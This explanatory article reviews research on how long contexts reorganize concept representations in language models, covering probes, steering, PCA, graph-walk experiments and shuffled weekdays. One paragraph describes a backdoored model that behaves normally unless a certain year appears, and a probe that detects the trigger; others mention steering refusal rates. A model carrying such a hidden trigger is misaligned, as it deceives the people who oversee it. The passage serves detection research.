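# How context reorganizes the geometry of concepts in language models

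## Concept directions and the assumption that they stay fixed

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It turns every word into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers that can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The geometry of concepts is the arrangement of these points. It includes which words lie near each other and along which directions true statements differ from false ones. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of models, use this geometry to identify what a model represents and sometimes to change what it does. Most of their tools assume that the arrangement stays fixed after training. Since the end of 2024, several groups have tested whether it changes as a model reads a long text.

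### From tokens to activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts as a vector that is the same wherever the token occurs, and the model passes this vector through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which carry information between positions. Each head assigns a weight to the current position and every earlier one, with the weights summing to one, and adds the weighted sum of information from those positions to the current position's vector. The second is a small feed-forward network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), which then transforms the vector at each position separately.

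Both parts add their output to the vector already in place. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the update, leaving out some rescaling, as

h(after the layer) = h(before the layer) + attention output + MLP output.

The vector h at one token position after one layer is called an activation. Each layer adds to a running vector called the residual stream, and the model computes next-token probabilities from its final state.

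The word "bank", an example in the same survey, shows why one word has many activations. It starts as the same vector in "river bank" and "savings bank". Attention heads then add information from "river" in one case and from "savings" in the other, and later layers build on the difference. Heads in these models don't attend to later words, so a word that follows "bank" cannot alter the activation at "bank".

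Context has a large effect on activations. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) approximated each activation in samples of ordinary text as a combination of the activations before it. The preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance. Activations also spread over more dimensions later in a text. It is still an open question whether the directions that give activations their meaning change with context too.

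### The linear representation hypothesis

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) traces the idea that directions carry meaning back to word vectors. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". This means that one fixed vector leads from male to female, and adding it to "king" gives a vector near "queen". The linear representation hypothesis extends this to concepts in general. It holds that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, so that an activation further along the direction contains more of the concept.

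The strong claim that a network represents every concept it uses as a single direction is false as stated. Some language models, for instance, place the days of the week on a circle, which no single straight line can capture. The weak claim that a network represents some concepts this way is hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that a given counterexample was not one of those concepts.

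Lee and colleagues propose that a claim of this kind should name the model, layer, concept and dataset, because changing any of them can reverse the conclusion. In one of their examples, GloVe, an early set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one. In another, researchers tried to read the board position from inside a small model trained on the game Othello. They could tell black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but reached 99% when they distinguished "my" stones from "your" stones instead.

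A claim about a concept direction must name the dataset it applies to. Evidence that a direction separates true from false answers in one-line prompts therefore does not show that it does so in long conversations, which are a different dataset.

### Reading a direction and pushing along it

To find a concept direction, researchers collect labeled examples. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for a direction of factuality. They wrote short yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, paired each question with both answers, and recorded the activation at the "Yes" or "No" token. They then fitted a logistic regression to find the weights that best separate the activations for factual answers from those for non-factual ones. A simpler method is to subtract the average activation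 for non-factual answers from the average for factual ones. Both methods produce a vector w, the concept direction.

A linear probe uses w to classify new activations:

score = w·h + b

Here w·h means multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding up the products. The result measures how far h extends along w. The constant b sets the zero point, and the probe compares the score with a threshold.

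Suppose activations had three entries instead of thousands, and the fit gave w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −0.5. The question is whether ice floats on water. If the activation at the answer "Yes" is (1.0, 0.2, 0.4), its score is 2.0 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If the activation at "No" is (0.1, 0.6, 0.4), its score is 0.2 − 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.7. With a threshold of zero, the probe correctly labels "Yes" factual and "No" non-factual.

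High accuracy on such a task means that the concept can be decoded from the activation, but not that the model uses this information. Later layers may ignore it, and the probe may have learned something that merely correlates with the concept in the examples. The accuracy may also come from the probe's own capacity to fit labels. To check for this, Barez and colleagues recommend assigning the labels at random, refitting the probe, and seeing how much of the accuracy remains.

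In steering, the researcher intervenes while the model runs, replacing an activation h with h + αv, where v is a concept direction and α sets the size of the change. If the output shifts as expected, the direction has some causal influence on behavior. In the best-known case, researchers average the activations on prompts that a model refuses and subtract the average on prompts it answers. They can use the resulting vector to make the model refuse more or less often, but the model may also represent refusal in other ways.

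Directions can represent broader things than single facts or acts. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had models answer 240 questions as themselves and while playing each of 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. They subtracted the average activation over the characters from the average when the model answered as itself. The resulting direction measures how far the model is behaving as the helpful assistant its makers trained. Steering the models toward the assistant end made them less likely to comply with prompts asking them to adopt a harmful persona.

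### What a two-dimensional plot can hide

Unlike probing, which starts from a concept the researcher already has in mind, principal component analysis (PCA) starts from the points alone. Suppose a cloud of points in a room is shaped like a surfboard hanging at a slant. The first principal component runs along the length of the board, where the points spread most. The second runs across its width, at a right angle to the first, and the third runs through its thickness. A two-dimensional PCA plot shows the board face on and leaves out its thickness.

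Activations have thousands of dimensions, and a flat plot shows only two, so points that touch in the plot may be far apart in a direction it leaves out.

PCA also ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, regardless of how the network uses them. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify two properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard, and got both right on every new test input. The easy property explained over 50% of the variance in the layer just before the output, and the hard one about 5%. A plot of the top components showed clear clusters for the easy property and no visible trace of the hard one. Not seeing a structure in a PCA plot is therefore weak evidence that it is absent, and more than a plot is needed to establish that the network relies on a structure that does appear.

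PCA also computes new axes for each set of points, which makes plots from different contexts hard to compare. If a plot made early in a text looks different from one made late, the vectors may have moved a great deal. Alternatively, the axes may have changed because the points now vary most in different directions, while the earlier arrangement remains in components that the plot omits.

### Learning without a change of weights

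Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that define what its layers compute, and ordinary use doesn't change them. But a model can still learn a task from examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. If the prompt gives three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word, the model will usually supply the French. Because the weights are the same with or without the examples, the examples must change the model's behavior by changing its activations.

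*ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"; Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a made-up product. If a user tells a model that a company has launched a product called "strawberry", the word no longer refers to a fruit, and ideally the model's vector for it would change to match. The vector could stay mostly the same, with a little information about products added. It could also move to a new position near the vectors for the words it now belongs with, which would change the geometry.

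Theory does not seem to settle whether concept directions stay fixed across contexts. Later layers read the residual stream with the same weights at every token position, which should favor a stable code, because if factuality moved to another direction, whatever read it from the old one would get the wrong answer. But what attention heads attend to depends on the context, and MLPs respond to the whole vector at once, so the same weights can process the same direction differently in different contexts.

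### The assumption and two ways to test it

*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) observes that a large part of the research on steering and alignment treats concepts as stable directions that can be reliably manipulated. *Representations in Motion* (2026) notes that researchers usually extract such a direction at one fixed layer. They also usually extract it from short prompts, which are quick to write and easy to label, and then apply it to much longer texts.

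In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They left long prompts out of the training data because including them raised the cost of training more than tenfold, but the probes still had to work on the long prompts that users send. Much of the paper concerns probe designs meant to cope with this difference in length. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) takes probes that detect when a single question lacks the information needed to answer it, and applies them unchanged to conversations of several turns. Lu and colleagues built their assistant direction from answers to single questions and then tracked it over conversations of up to 15 turns. They also used those single answers to set a minimum score along the direction, and steered the model during later conversations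 to keep the score from falling below it.

The practice has had successes. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model with a hidden trigger, which behaved normally unless the prompt gave a certain year. A direction built from little more than yes and no answers to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly. However, MacDiarmid and colleagues suspected that the two groups lay so far apart that many other directions would have worked equally well. If so, we can learn little from this success about how well a direction keeps its meaning in general.

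The assumption can fail in more than one way, and the remedies differ. The probe for floating ice gave scores of 1.5 for "Yes" and −0.7 for "No". Suppose a long context adds the same vector to every activation and lowers all scores by 2, to −0.5 and −2.7. The direction still ranks the answers correctly, but the probe now classifies both as non-factual. A new threshold would fix this. Suppose instead that the difference between factual and non-factual answers has rotated away from w. Then changing the threshold doesn't help, and one has to fit a new direction. If the two answers swap scores, the probe gives both the wrong label with high confidence. Steering along w may also fail, because moving activations in that direction no longer has the effect it had in the short prompts.

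Experimenters have tested the assumption in two settings. In the first, which Park and colleagues developed, experimenters assign common words with no obvious relation to each other to the points of a hidden graph, such as a grid or a ring, and feed the model a long sequence of moves between neighboring words. Each word has a meaning from training and gets a position from the context, and the experimenters know both exactly. They can then track how the activations are arranged as the sequence grows. Park and colleagues do this with PCA plots, which they acknowledge have pitfalls, and with a numerical measure of how close the activations of neighboring words are.

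The second setting is conversation. Lampinen and colleagues fit a factuality direction on short questions, then put a conversation before questions of the same kind and read the scores after each turn. This is much closer to how a deployed probe is used than a walk on a grid of words, but the results are harder to interpret. A score that changes mid-conversation may mean that the geometry has changed and the direction no longer tracks factuality, or that the direction has kept its meaning and the model now treats a different answer as true.

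## Unrelated words arranged on a grid

In the graph-tracing task of Park and colleagues, a model reads a sequence of moves on a hidden graph, which is a set of nodes with links between some of them. Each node carries one word, and two words are neighbors if a link joins their nodes. The model's input never describes the graph, so the model can learn about the links only from the order of the words.

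### The hidden grid

In the main experiment, the graph is a 4 by 4 grid:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | house | box | rock |
| bird | milk | sand | math |
| car | plane | sun | code |
| egg | opera | mango | phone |

Links run only horizontally and vertically. The experimenters start at one word, step to a random neighbor, write it down, and repeat. One walk begins "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera". They gave walks of up to 1,400 words to Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer model from Meta. Each word is a single token, so each occurrence has one activation per layer. The next word is never certain, because corner words have two neighbors, other edge words three, and inner words four. The best prediction spreads the probability over the current word's neighbors.

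The words are placed at random. A few neighbors happen to be related in meaning, such as car and plane, or math and code, but apple and mango, both fruits, are five steps apart on a grid where the greatest distance is six.

A second version uses ten foods on a ring, in the order apple, lettuce, grape, fig, carrot, pear, orange, onion, tomato, and banana. The model reads randomly drawn pairs of neighbors, such as apple and banana, then orange and onion, instead of a walk. A third version places 30 words on a hexagonal lattice, a honeycomb in which no word has more than three neighbors.

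### From activations to a map

To see how the model arranges the words after a given length of context, Park and colleagues take the most recent 50 tokens and record the activation at each one after layer 26. They then average the activations for each word, which gives 16 class means, each a vector of 4,096 numbers. They run PCA on these vectors and plot each word at its coordinates on the first two principal components. The graph is not an input to the PCA, and they draw its links on the plot afterwards.

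A long random walk visits each of the 16 words in proportion to how many neighbors it has, so in a 50-token window a corner word appears about twice and an inner word about four times. Some words may not appear at all. Park and colleagues therefore ran a batch of 16 walks, one starting from each word, and pooled the activations.

They plotted the class means after 200, 400 and 1,400 tokens. The grid is still forming at 400 tokens, and at 1,400 the 16 words lie in recognizable rows and columns, with neighbors next to each other. In plots of every second layer, the grid is clearest in the deeper layers.

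When the words are arranged on a ring, the representations of apple and orange are close together at layer 6, as one would expect of two fruits. By layer 26 they are on nearly opposite sides, which matches their positions on the ring, where they are four steps apart and the maximum is five. The early layers thus still reflect what the words meant in training, while the later ones increasingly reflect the context. The separation is also clearer after 400 tokens than after 100. The new arrangement doesn't always dominate, however. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a shuffled ring, the first two components still showed the ordinary weekly order, and the new order appeared only in the next two.

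The grid in the plot is wide in the middle and narrow toward the edges. Park and colleagues attribute this to how often the walk visits each word. Because the grid has borders, the walk passes through the four inner words more often than through the outer ones, and about twice as often as through the corners.

The map doesn't depend on the exact way of averaging. Arditi (2026) reproduced it on the same model and grid with a 200-token window in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. The blogger jackransome objected in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* that a fixed window averages over a different number of occurrences for each word. Averaging over the last four occurrences of every word instead gave steadier plots, and the grid still appeared within 900 tokens.

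Park and colleagues also got similar results with the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, with a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions, and with Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The pattern was sometimes harder to find. For the rings, they show middle layers instead of the last one, and in Llama-3.2-1B the ring appeared in the second and third components.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B, using grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. It randomly assigned words to nodes many times, including 50 times for the 5 by 5 grid it plots, so a lucky placement of related words cannot explain the result. It also found that for some combinations of model and graph, the arrangement formed early and then got worse as the context grew.

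### Measuring the arrangement

A plot of two components can mislead, so Park and colleagues also measured the arrangement in all dimensions at once. Their measure is the Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ A(i,j) ‖h(i) − h(j)‖²

The sum runs over all pairs of words i and j. A(i,j) is 1 if the two words are neighbors and 0 otherwise, h(i) is the class mean of word i, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The energy is therefore the sum of squared distances between neighbors, with each link counted twice, once as (i,j) and once as (j,i).

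Suppose there are only three words, apple, bird and car, in a line with two links, and the vectors have two entries instead of 4,096. Early in the context, apple is at (0, 0), bird at (3, 4) and car at (1, 0). The squared distance from apple to bird is 9 + 16 = 25, and from bird to car it is 4 + 16 = 20. The energy is 2 × (25 + 20) = 90. Later in the context, bird has moved to (1, 0) and car to (2, 0). Both links now have a squared distance of 1, and the energy is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. The distance between apple and car has grown from 1 to 2, but this doesn't affect the energy because no link joins them.

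The example also shows a weakness of the measure. If all three words moved to the same point, the energy would be zero, the lowest possible value, even though there would be no map. Park and colleagues call this the degenerate solution. They argue that this can't be happening in the models, because the words stay apart in the PCA plots, the energy never reaches zero, and the models still predict valid neighbors.

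As a further check, they standardized the vectors before computing the energy, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. This rules out the degenerate solution, because vectors that all coincide have a standard deviation of zero. The standardized energy behaves similarly but is noisier, especially on the rings. It also varies proportionally less: for Llama-3.1-8B on the 4 by 4 grid, the plotted values lie between roughly 0.09 and 0.13, compared with roughly 0.01 to 0.05 before standardizing. Some of the original fall may therefore have come from all the words drawing closer together, not just neighbors.

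Lepori and colleagues deal with the problem by dividing the energy by the sum of squared distances over all pairs, neighbors or not. In the example, the ratio falls from 90/92, or 0.98, to 4/12, or 0.33. Shrinking all the vectors by the same factor would leave the ratio unchanged. They also measure the correlation between the distance of two words in activation space and the number of steps between them on the graph, which takes account of words that are far apart on the graph. On the 5 by 5 grid, the ratio falls and the correlation rises as the context grows, which is better evidence for a map than the raw energy alone.

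Dirichlet energy may also help explain why the grid is narrow at its edges. Park and colleagues prove that vectors which minimize this energy, under a condition that excludes the degenerate solution, trace the graph in their first two principal components. In the minimum-energy drawing of a 4 by 4 grid, the two middle rows are about 1.4 times as far apart as an outer row and the row next to it. This is true even if all the words are equally frequent, so frequency may be only part of the reason for the distortion.

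### Predicting the next step

The map would be of limited interest if the model couldn't do the task. Several next words are valid at each step, so Park and colleagues add up the probability the model gives to all the valid neighbors of the current word, and call the total rule-following accuracy. If the current word is "apple" and the model gives 50% to its neighbor "bird", 30% to its neighbor "house" and 20% to words that aren't neighbors, its accuracy at that step is 80%. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 16 words would score about 19%, since a word on this grid has three neighbors on average. In Arditi's reproduction, Llama-3.1-8B reached about 90% after roughly 1,000 tokens.

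Accuracy rises slowly at first, then much faster after a certain amount of context. Park and colleagues located this transition by plotting accuracy against context length on a logarithmic scale, fitting two straight line segments to the curve, and finding where they meet. The transition comes at about 26 examples for the 16-word grid and about 13 for the ten-word ring.

The energy reaches its minimum shortly before the fast phase begins. Park and colleagues observed this order in all five models on all three graphs. They conclude that the model learns the structure of the data before it can make valid predictions, and that the reorganization allows it to perform well. The order of events is consistent with this, but it would be the same if one process lowered the energy and another, slower to take effect, produced the predictions. They have more direct evidence from a preliminary experiment.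 When they moved a word's activation along the principal components, the predictions shifted partway toward another word's neighbors.

The energy may also reach its minimum too early to reflect a complete map of the grid. If the minimum comes before about the 26th word, the walk cannot yet have crossed all 24 links, because eight of the words have three neighbors and covering every link requires crossing some of them twice. The grid becomes easy to see only hundreds of tokens later. Low energy at that early stage means that neighbors are close together on average, but not that the model has learned the whole grid.

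### Could the model simply be copying?

There is a much simpler way to do the task. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, the model can predict "bird" when "apple" comes up again. Park and colleagues call this the memorization solution, and they compared the model's accuracy with two versions of it. In the one-shot version, the model predicts a valid neighbor with certainty if the current word has already appeared once, and otherwise scores zero. In the two-shot version, the word must have appeared twice. For a graph of n words and a context of l words, the expected accuracies are

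p₁ = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l

p₂ = p₁ − l × (1/n) × ((n − 1)/n)^(l − 1)

The term ((n − 1)/n)^l is the probability that l random draws all miss a given word, so p₁ is the probability that at least one draw hits it. The formula for p₂ then subtracts the probability of exactly one hit. For a grid of 25 words, the formulas give the following values:

| Words of context | One-shot | Two-shot |
|---|---|---|
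| 4 | 15% | 1% |
| 8 | 28% | 4% |
| 16 | 48% | 13% |
| 32 | 73% | 37% |
| 64 | 93% | 73% |
| 128 | 99% | 97% |

Park and colleagues plotted both curves next to Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a grid of 25 words and a ring of 50, and neither curve matched it. They conclude that memorization cannot explain the result.

That conclusion seems too strong to us. The comparison rules out a model that copies perfectly after a pair has appeared once or twice and has learned nothing else, but not one that copies imperfectly, for example by becoming more confident each time a pair is repeated. Arditi points out that in a random walk any word that has followed the current one is a valid next step, so copying can never produce a wrong answer. Copying can also account for several neighbors at once, if the model divides its probability among all the words that have followed "apple".

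The formulas also describe the walks poorly because they assume each word is drawn independently, with all words equally likely. A walk stays in one area for a while and often doubles back. On the 4 by 4 grid, it returns to the word it left two steps earlier one time in three, whereas an independent draw would hit that word one time in 16. A copier therefore gets its first chances to copy sooner than the formulas imply.

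In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem when they reran the task on 3 by 3 and 4 by 4 grids with models of 360 million to 3 billion parameters. In 200 trials, each with new words and a new walk, they counted how often the current word had already appeared once or twice with a successor. They describe the resulting curves as showing when copying becomes possible, not as an upper limit on what a model could learn about the graph.

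An even simpler rule would beat both baselines. Links work in both directions, so the word just before the current one is always a valid neighbor. A model that always predicted that word would score 100% from the second word of the walk onward. High rule-following accuracy therefore doesn't require any knowledge of the grid, although the real models' slow start suggests that they don't follow this rule.

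The results on larger hexagonal graphs are even harder to reconcile with the claim that memorization is excluded. On graphs of 48, 70, 126 and 286 words, Llama-3.1-8B was generally less accurate than both baselines. Park and colleagues suggest that the model may use a different process on these graphs. But an imperfect copier would also score below a perfect one, and these results give no reason to think the model is doing anything more sophisticated than copying. It would be better evidence against memorization if the model gave high probability to valid steps that the walk had not yet taken in either direction. Rule-following accuracy doesn't separate these from steps the walk has already taken.

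### How sudden is the change?

Park and colleagues describe the reorganization as "sudden" in their abstract and the change in performance as "abrupt, discontinuous" in an appendix. But in the caption to their main plot of energy and accuracy, they write that the model "continuously develops" its representation. In the body of the paper, they compare the reorganization to a second-order phase transition, in which a quantity changes without a jump but its slope changes abruptly. This last description fits the accuracy curves best.

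Even the break in slope should be interpreted carefully, because context length is plotted on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step to the right doubles the context. The two-shot baseline in the table above is a smooth formula with no transition, but it gains 3 percentage points when the context doubles from 4 to 8 words and 36 points when it doubles from 32 to 64. On a logarithmic scale, this also looks like a slow phase followed by a fast one, and fitting two line segments to it would produce a transition point. We think "sudden" fairly describes how the curves look on that scale, but their shape is not evidence that the model switches from one way of working to another.

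The transition point comes later in the context as the graph gets larger. Park and colleagues tested grids of 16 to 361 words and rings of 10 to 1,000. On the grids, the transition point follows a power law, which means it grows in proportion to a fixed power of the graph's size. The hexagonal graphs show the same pattern. This makes it possible to predict how much context a model will need for a graph of a given size.

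The power law is less informative about what the model is doing, because copying would also produce one. For all but the smallest graphs, the memorization formulas depend almost entirely on the ratio of l to n, so a copier needs twice as much context to reach the same accuracy on a graph with twice as many words. This is a power law with an exponent of one. Only the value of the exponent could help to distinguish inference from copying.

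Park and colleagues propose a different explanation, based on percolation theory, which describes what happens when links are added at random between unconnected nodes. At a certain density, the small clusters suddenly join into one that spans much of the graph. The model's accuracy may start to rise quickly when the links it has seen form a similar cluster. They call the analogy loose, mainly because their graphs are small, and say that a proper test would need graph sizes that differ by at least a factor of 100.

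The ring seems to be a problem for this idea. A ring missing two links splits into two pieces, and a ring missing three splits into three, so almost every link has to be present before a large piece forms. Accuracy starts rising quickly at about 13 examples, but after 13 random pairs the ten-word ring is still missing two or three links on average.

### Similar maps in the human brain

Park and colleagues note that neuroscientists have used a version of this task with pictures and obtained similar results in people. For example, in *A map of abstract relational knowledge in the human hippocampal–entorhinal cortex* (2017), Garvert, Dolan and Behrens showed 23 volunteers a sequence of about 1,600 pictures of everyday objects, ordered by random walks on a hidden graph of 12 objects. The volunteers pressed a button to indicate which way each object faced, a task unrelated to the order, and none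 reported noticing any structure in the sequence.

The next day, the researchers scanned the volunteers' brains while showing them seven of the objects in random order. They relied on adaptation, in which a brain region responds less to a stimulus if it has just responded to a similar one. In the entorhinal cortex, a region involved in memory and navigation, the response to an object was weaker when the previous object was closer to it on the graph. The number of links between two objects predicted the response, but the average time between them during training did not. The researchers also treated the responses as distances and used them to draw the objects in two dimensions. The layout resembled the graph, with a correlation of 0.65 between the two sets of distances.

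But Garvert and colleagues found no evidence that the brain places the objects in an ordinary flat space. The brain responses fitted better with a measure that counts all the paths between two objects and gives short paths more weight. This measure is roughly how likely one object is to lead to another. A separate group of 26 people also responded faster to an object when the measure put it close to the previous one.

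The two kinds of experiment produce similar pictures but differ in two ways. The volunteers retained overnight what they had learned, while a language model's map exists only in the activations for one text. The researchers also tested the volunteers on objects in random order, so an object's neighbors on the graph were no more likely than other objects to come just before it. In the grid experiments, every activation averaged for a word comes from a position directly after one of that word's neighbors, except any at the very start of a walk.

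## Shuffled weekdays: when the context contradicts what the model has learned

Most of the words on the grid had little to do with one another, so a new arrangement contradicted almost nothing the model had learned. But the names of the weekdays appear in the same order throughout a model's training, and its activations reflect that order. Park and colleagues used the seven names to see what happens when a context puts them in a different order.

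### The calendar circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for concepts that need more than one direction. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. They reasoned that a circle would take up many similar dictionary vectors, so they grouped the vectors by similarity and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. For one group from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, PCA showed the seven weekdays around a circle in calendar order. A group from Mistral 7B, a larger model, showed the same circle.

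To find out whether models use the circle, they wrote 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", one for each combination of seven days and seven intervals. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 managed only 8, although it has the circle too. Engels and colleagues then fitted a circular probe, a linear map from the first five principal components of an activation to the point

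(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

where k is the number of the day in the week. These points lie on a circle, about 51 degrees apart. The researchers edited the activation at the day's name, giving it the circle position of another day and setting everything else to the average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day.

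Later layers therefore use the position on the circle to identify the day the prompt named, but this doesn't mean the model counts forward by moving around the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, the model in Park and colleagues' experiment, converts days and months to numbers, adds them in the ordinary way, and converts the sum back. When the researchers copied part of the activation for "six months after August" into a plain addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, because August is the eighth month. The addition happens around layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. A probe can find the circle at the day's name across the layers, but it can't reliably find one at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

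The circle also seems to consist of seven separate places, with nothing meaningful between them. Engels and colleagues noticed that "very early on Monday" moves the activation slightly toward Sunday and "very late on Monday" moves it toward Tuesday, which suggested a continuous representation of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it by a similar amount, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the time of day the model predicted by little more than a minute at most.

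### A new ring for the same seven days

Park and colleagues arranged the seven days of the week in a ring, shuffled so that no two neighbors are consecutive days. They gave Llama-3.1-8B randomly drawn pairs of neighbors from this ring, then plotted the class means as in the grid experiment, but after layer 21.

In the first two principal components, the days still lie on a circle in calendar order, and lines connecting neighbors in the shuffled order cross the circle to form a star. In the third and fourth components, the days form a ring in the shuffled order.

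The model's predictions changed more than the plot of the first two components would suggest. Park and colleagues tracked the total probability the model gave to the current day's calendar neighbors and the total it gave to that day's neighbors on the new ring. The two rings share no links, so no word counts toward both totals. At the start of the context, the model predicts the calendar neighbors. Their probability drops very quickly at first and then slowly, while the new neighbors gain probability and overtake them within the 800 examples plotted. The model learns to predict the new order even though the calendar accounts for more of the variation among the days.

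They also measured the Dirichlet energy of the new ring separately for different components. This is possible because the components are perpendicular, so the squared distance between two days is the sum of the squared distances along each component. The energy falls in the third and fourth components but not in the first two, where days that are neighbors in the new order remain far apart on the calendar circle. However, the energy plot stops at a context length of about 30, while the predictions keep changing for hundreds of examples, so the plot can't show whether the calendar components change later, as the predictions come to follow the new order.

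### Replacing a structure or adding one

A context that gives the days a new order could either move them from their calendar positions to new ones in the same plane, or keep their old coordinates and add new ones in other dimensions. *Structured In-Context Task Representations*, an abstract on the same kind of experiment, describes the second case, in which the examples override what the model learned in training by creating a representation in other dimensions. But Park and colleagues write that the new structure is "unable to dominate" the old one. The two descriptions are compatible if "override" refers to the model's predictions and "dominate" refers to the geometry.

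The difference matters when reading a concept from a fixed direction. Suppose the week had only four days and activations had four entries. In ordinary text, the first two entries place the days at the corners of a square, in calendar order. Now suppose the context reorders the days as Monday, Wednesday, Tuesday, Thursday.

| Day | Ordinary text | New order added | New order replaces the old |
|---|---|---|---|
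| Monday | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Tuesday | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, −1, 0) | (−1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Wednesday | (−1, 0, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Thursday | (0, −1, 0, 0) | (0, −1, 0, −1) | (0, −1, 0, 0) |

A probe with the direction w = (1, 1, 0, 0) and a threshold of zero picks out the first half of the week. In ordinary text, Monday and Tuesday score 1, and Wednesday and Thursday score −1. If the context adds the new order, all four scores stay the same, because w has zeros where the new coordinates are. In general, adding a vector u to an activation h gives

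w·(h + u) = w·h + w·u

and w·u is zero whenever u is at right angles to w. If the new order replaces the old one, Tuesday scores −1 and Wednesday scores 1, so the probe gets both wrong.

The weekday plots don't establish that an old probe would still work, even though they look like addition. Principal components are always at right angles to one another, so the right angle between the new ring and the calendar circle is a product of the method. PCA also computes its axes from the activations in the shuffled context. If the calendar square had moved from the first two entries to the fifth and sixth, leaving zeros behind, PCA would still find it intact and in calendar order, but w would give every day a score of zero. Ruling this out would require fitting a probe on ordinary sentences and applying it unchanged after the shuffled pairs, which Park and colleagues did not do.

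Gupta and colleagues ran a similar test on ordinary text that was not chosen to contradict the calendar. They took 16-token excerpts from web pages, each ending in a weekday, used a third of them to find the plane of the circle, and examined the rest in that plane. They also replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six. The preceding text mostly shifted all seven days together and left their arrangement and orientation intact. But the shift was large. Activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, compared with a distance of 0.90 between neighboring days. Subtracting the shift shared by the seven versions of each excerpt reduced the scatter to 0.23. The directions of the calendar plane therefore seem to stay the same across short, ordinary contexts, although a fixed threshold might not work.

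It is also not entirely clear how much of the new ring comes from the context. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since days placed in random order around the plane of the third and fourth components would match a given ring only one time in 360. But an ordinary week may already contain other rings. If the distance between two days depends only on how far apart they are in the week, the principal components come in pairs, and each pair arranges the days in a ring. One pair gives the calendar order, and another moves forward three days at a time, giving Monday, Thursday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Tuesday, Friday. The spacing that Gupta and colleagues measured suggests that the days on the real circle are fairly close to evenly spaced.

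Only 23 of the 360 possible rings have no consecutive weekdays as neighbors, including the one that moves forward three days at a time. If the shuffled order resembled that ring, the new ring could appear in the third and fourth components even without the context. The falling energy is evidence against this because it indicates that these components changed as the model read the pairs. Plots for several shuffles, or for the same components in ordinary text, would be stronger evidence.

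### Other models and other ways of giving the order

The weekday result comes from one model, because Park and colleagues used their other four models only for graphs of unrelated words. The test is also small, with seven words. After PCA subtracts their average, seven points span at most six dimensions, and the two rings take up four of these. Because the order of the weekdays is so familiar, the result may not apply to concepts whose structure the model has learned less firmly.

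Two structures can also coexist when both come from the context. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, arranged the same 16 words on a grid and on a ring, then gave Llama-3.1-8B a mixture of 100-token stretches from walks on each. With an even mixture and 1,400 tokens of context, the grid appeared in some principal components and the ring in others. The weekday result is therefore less likely to depend on something peculiar to the calendar, though both results come from the same model.

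David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, tested the weekday conflict in eight models. Their prompt stated the new order as a rule, without example pairs, and said that the normal order did not apply. They took activations from the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, about three quarters of the way through the layers, and averaged them for each day over many questions. They then correlated the distances between these averages with the number of steps between the days, once for the new order and once for the calendar. A correlation near 1 means that the activations follow that order closely.

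| Model | New order | Calendar order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 31B | 0.87 | −0.03 |
| Gemma E2B | 0.60 | −0.06 |
| Qwen 27B | 0.67 | −0.01 |
| Qwen 9B | 0.10 | 0.44 |

In three of these models, from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families, the new order has almost completely displaced the calendar order, so the context seems to replace the old arrangement more than add to it. Qwen 9B keeps the calendar order. Llama-3.1-8B, the model that formed the new ring from examples, scored only 0.08 for the new order when given it as a rule.

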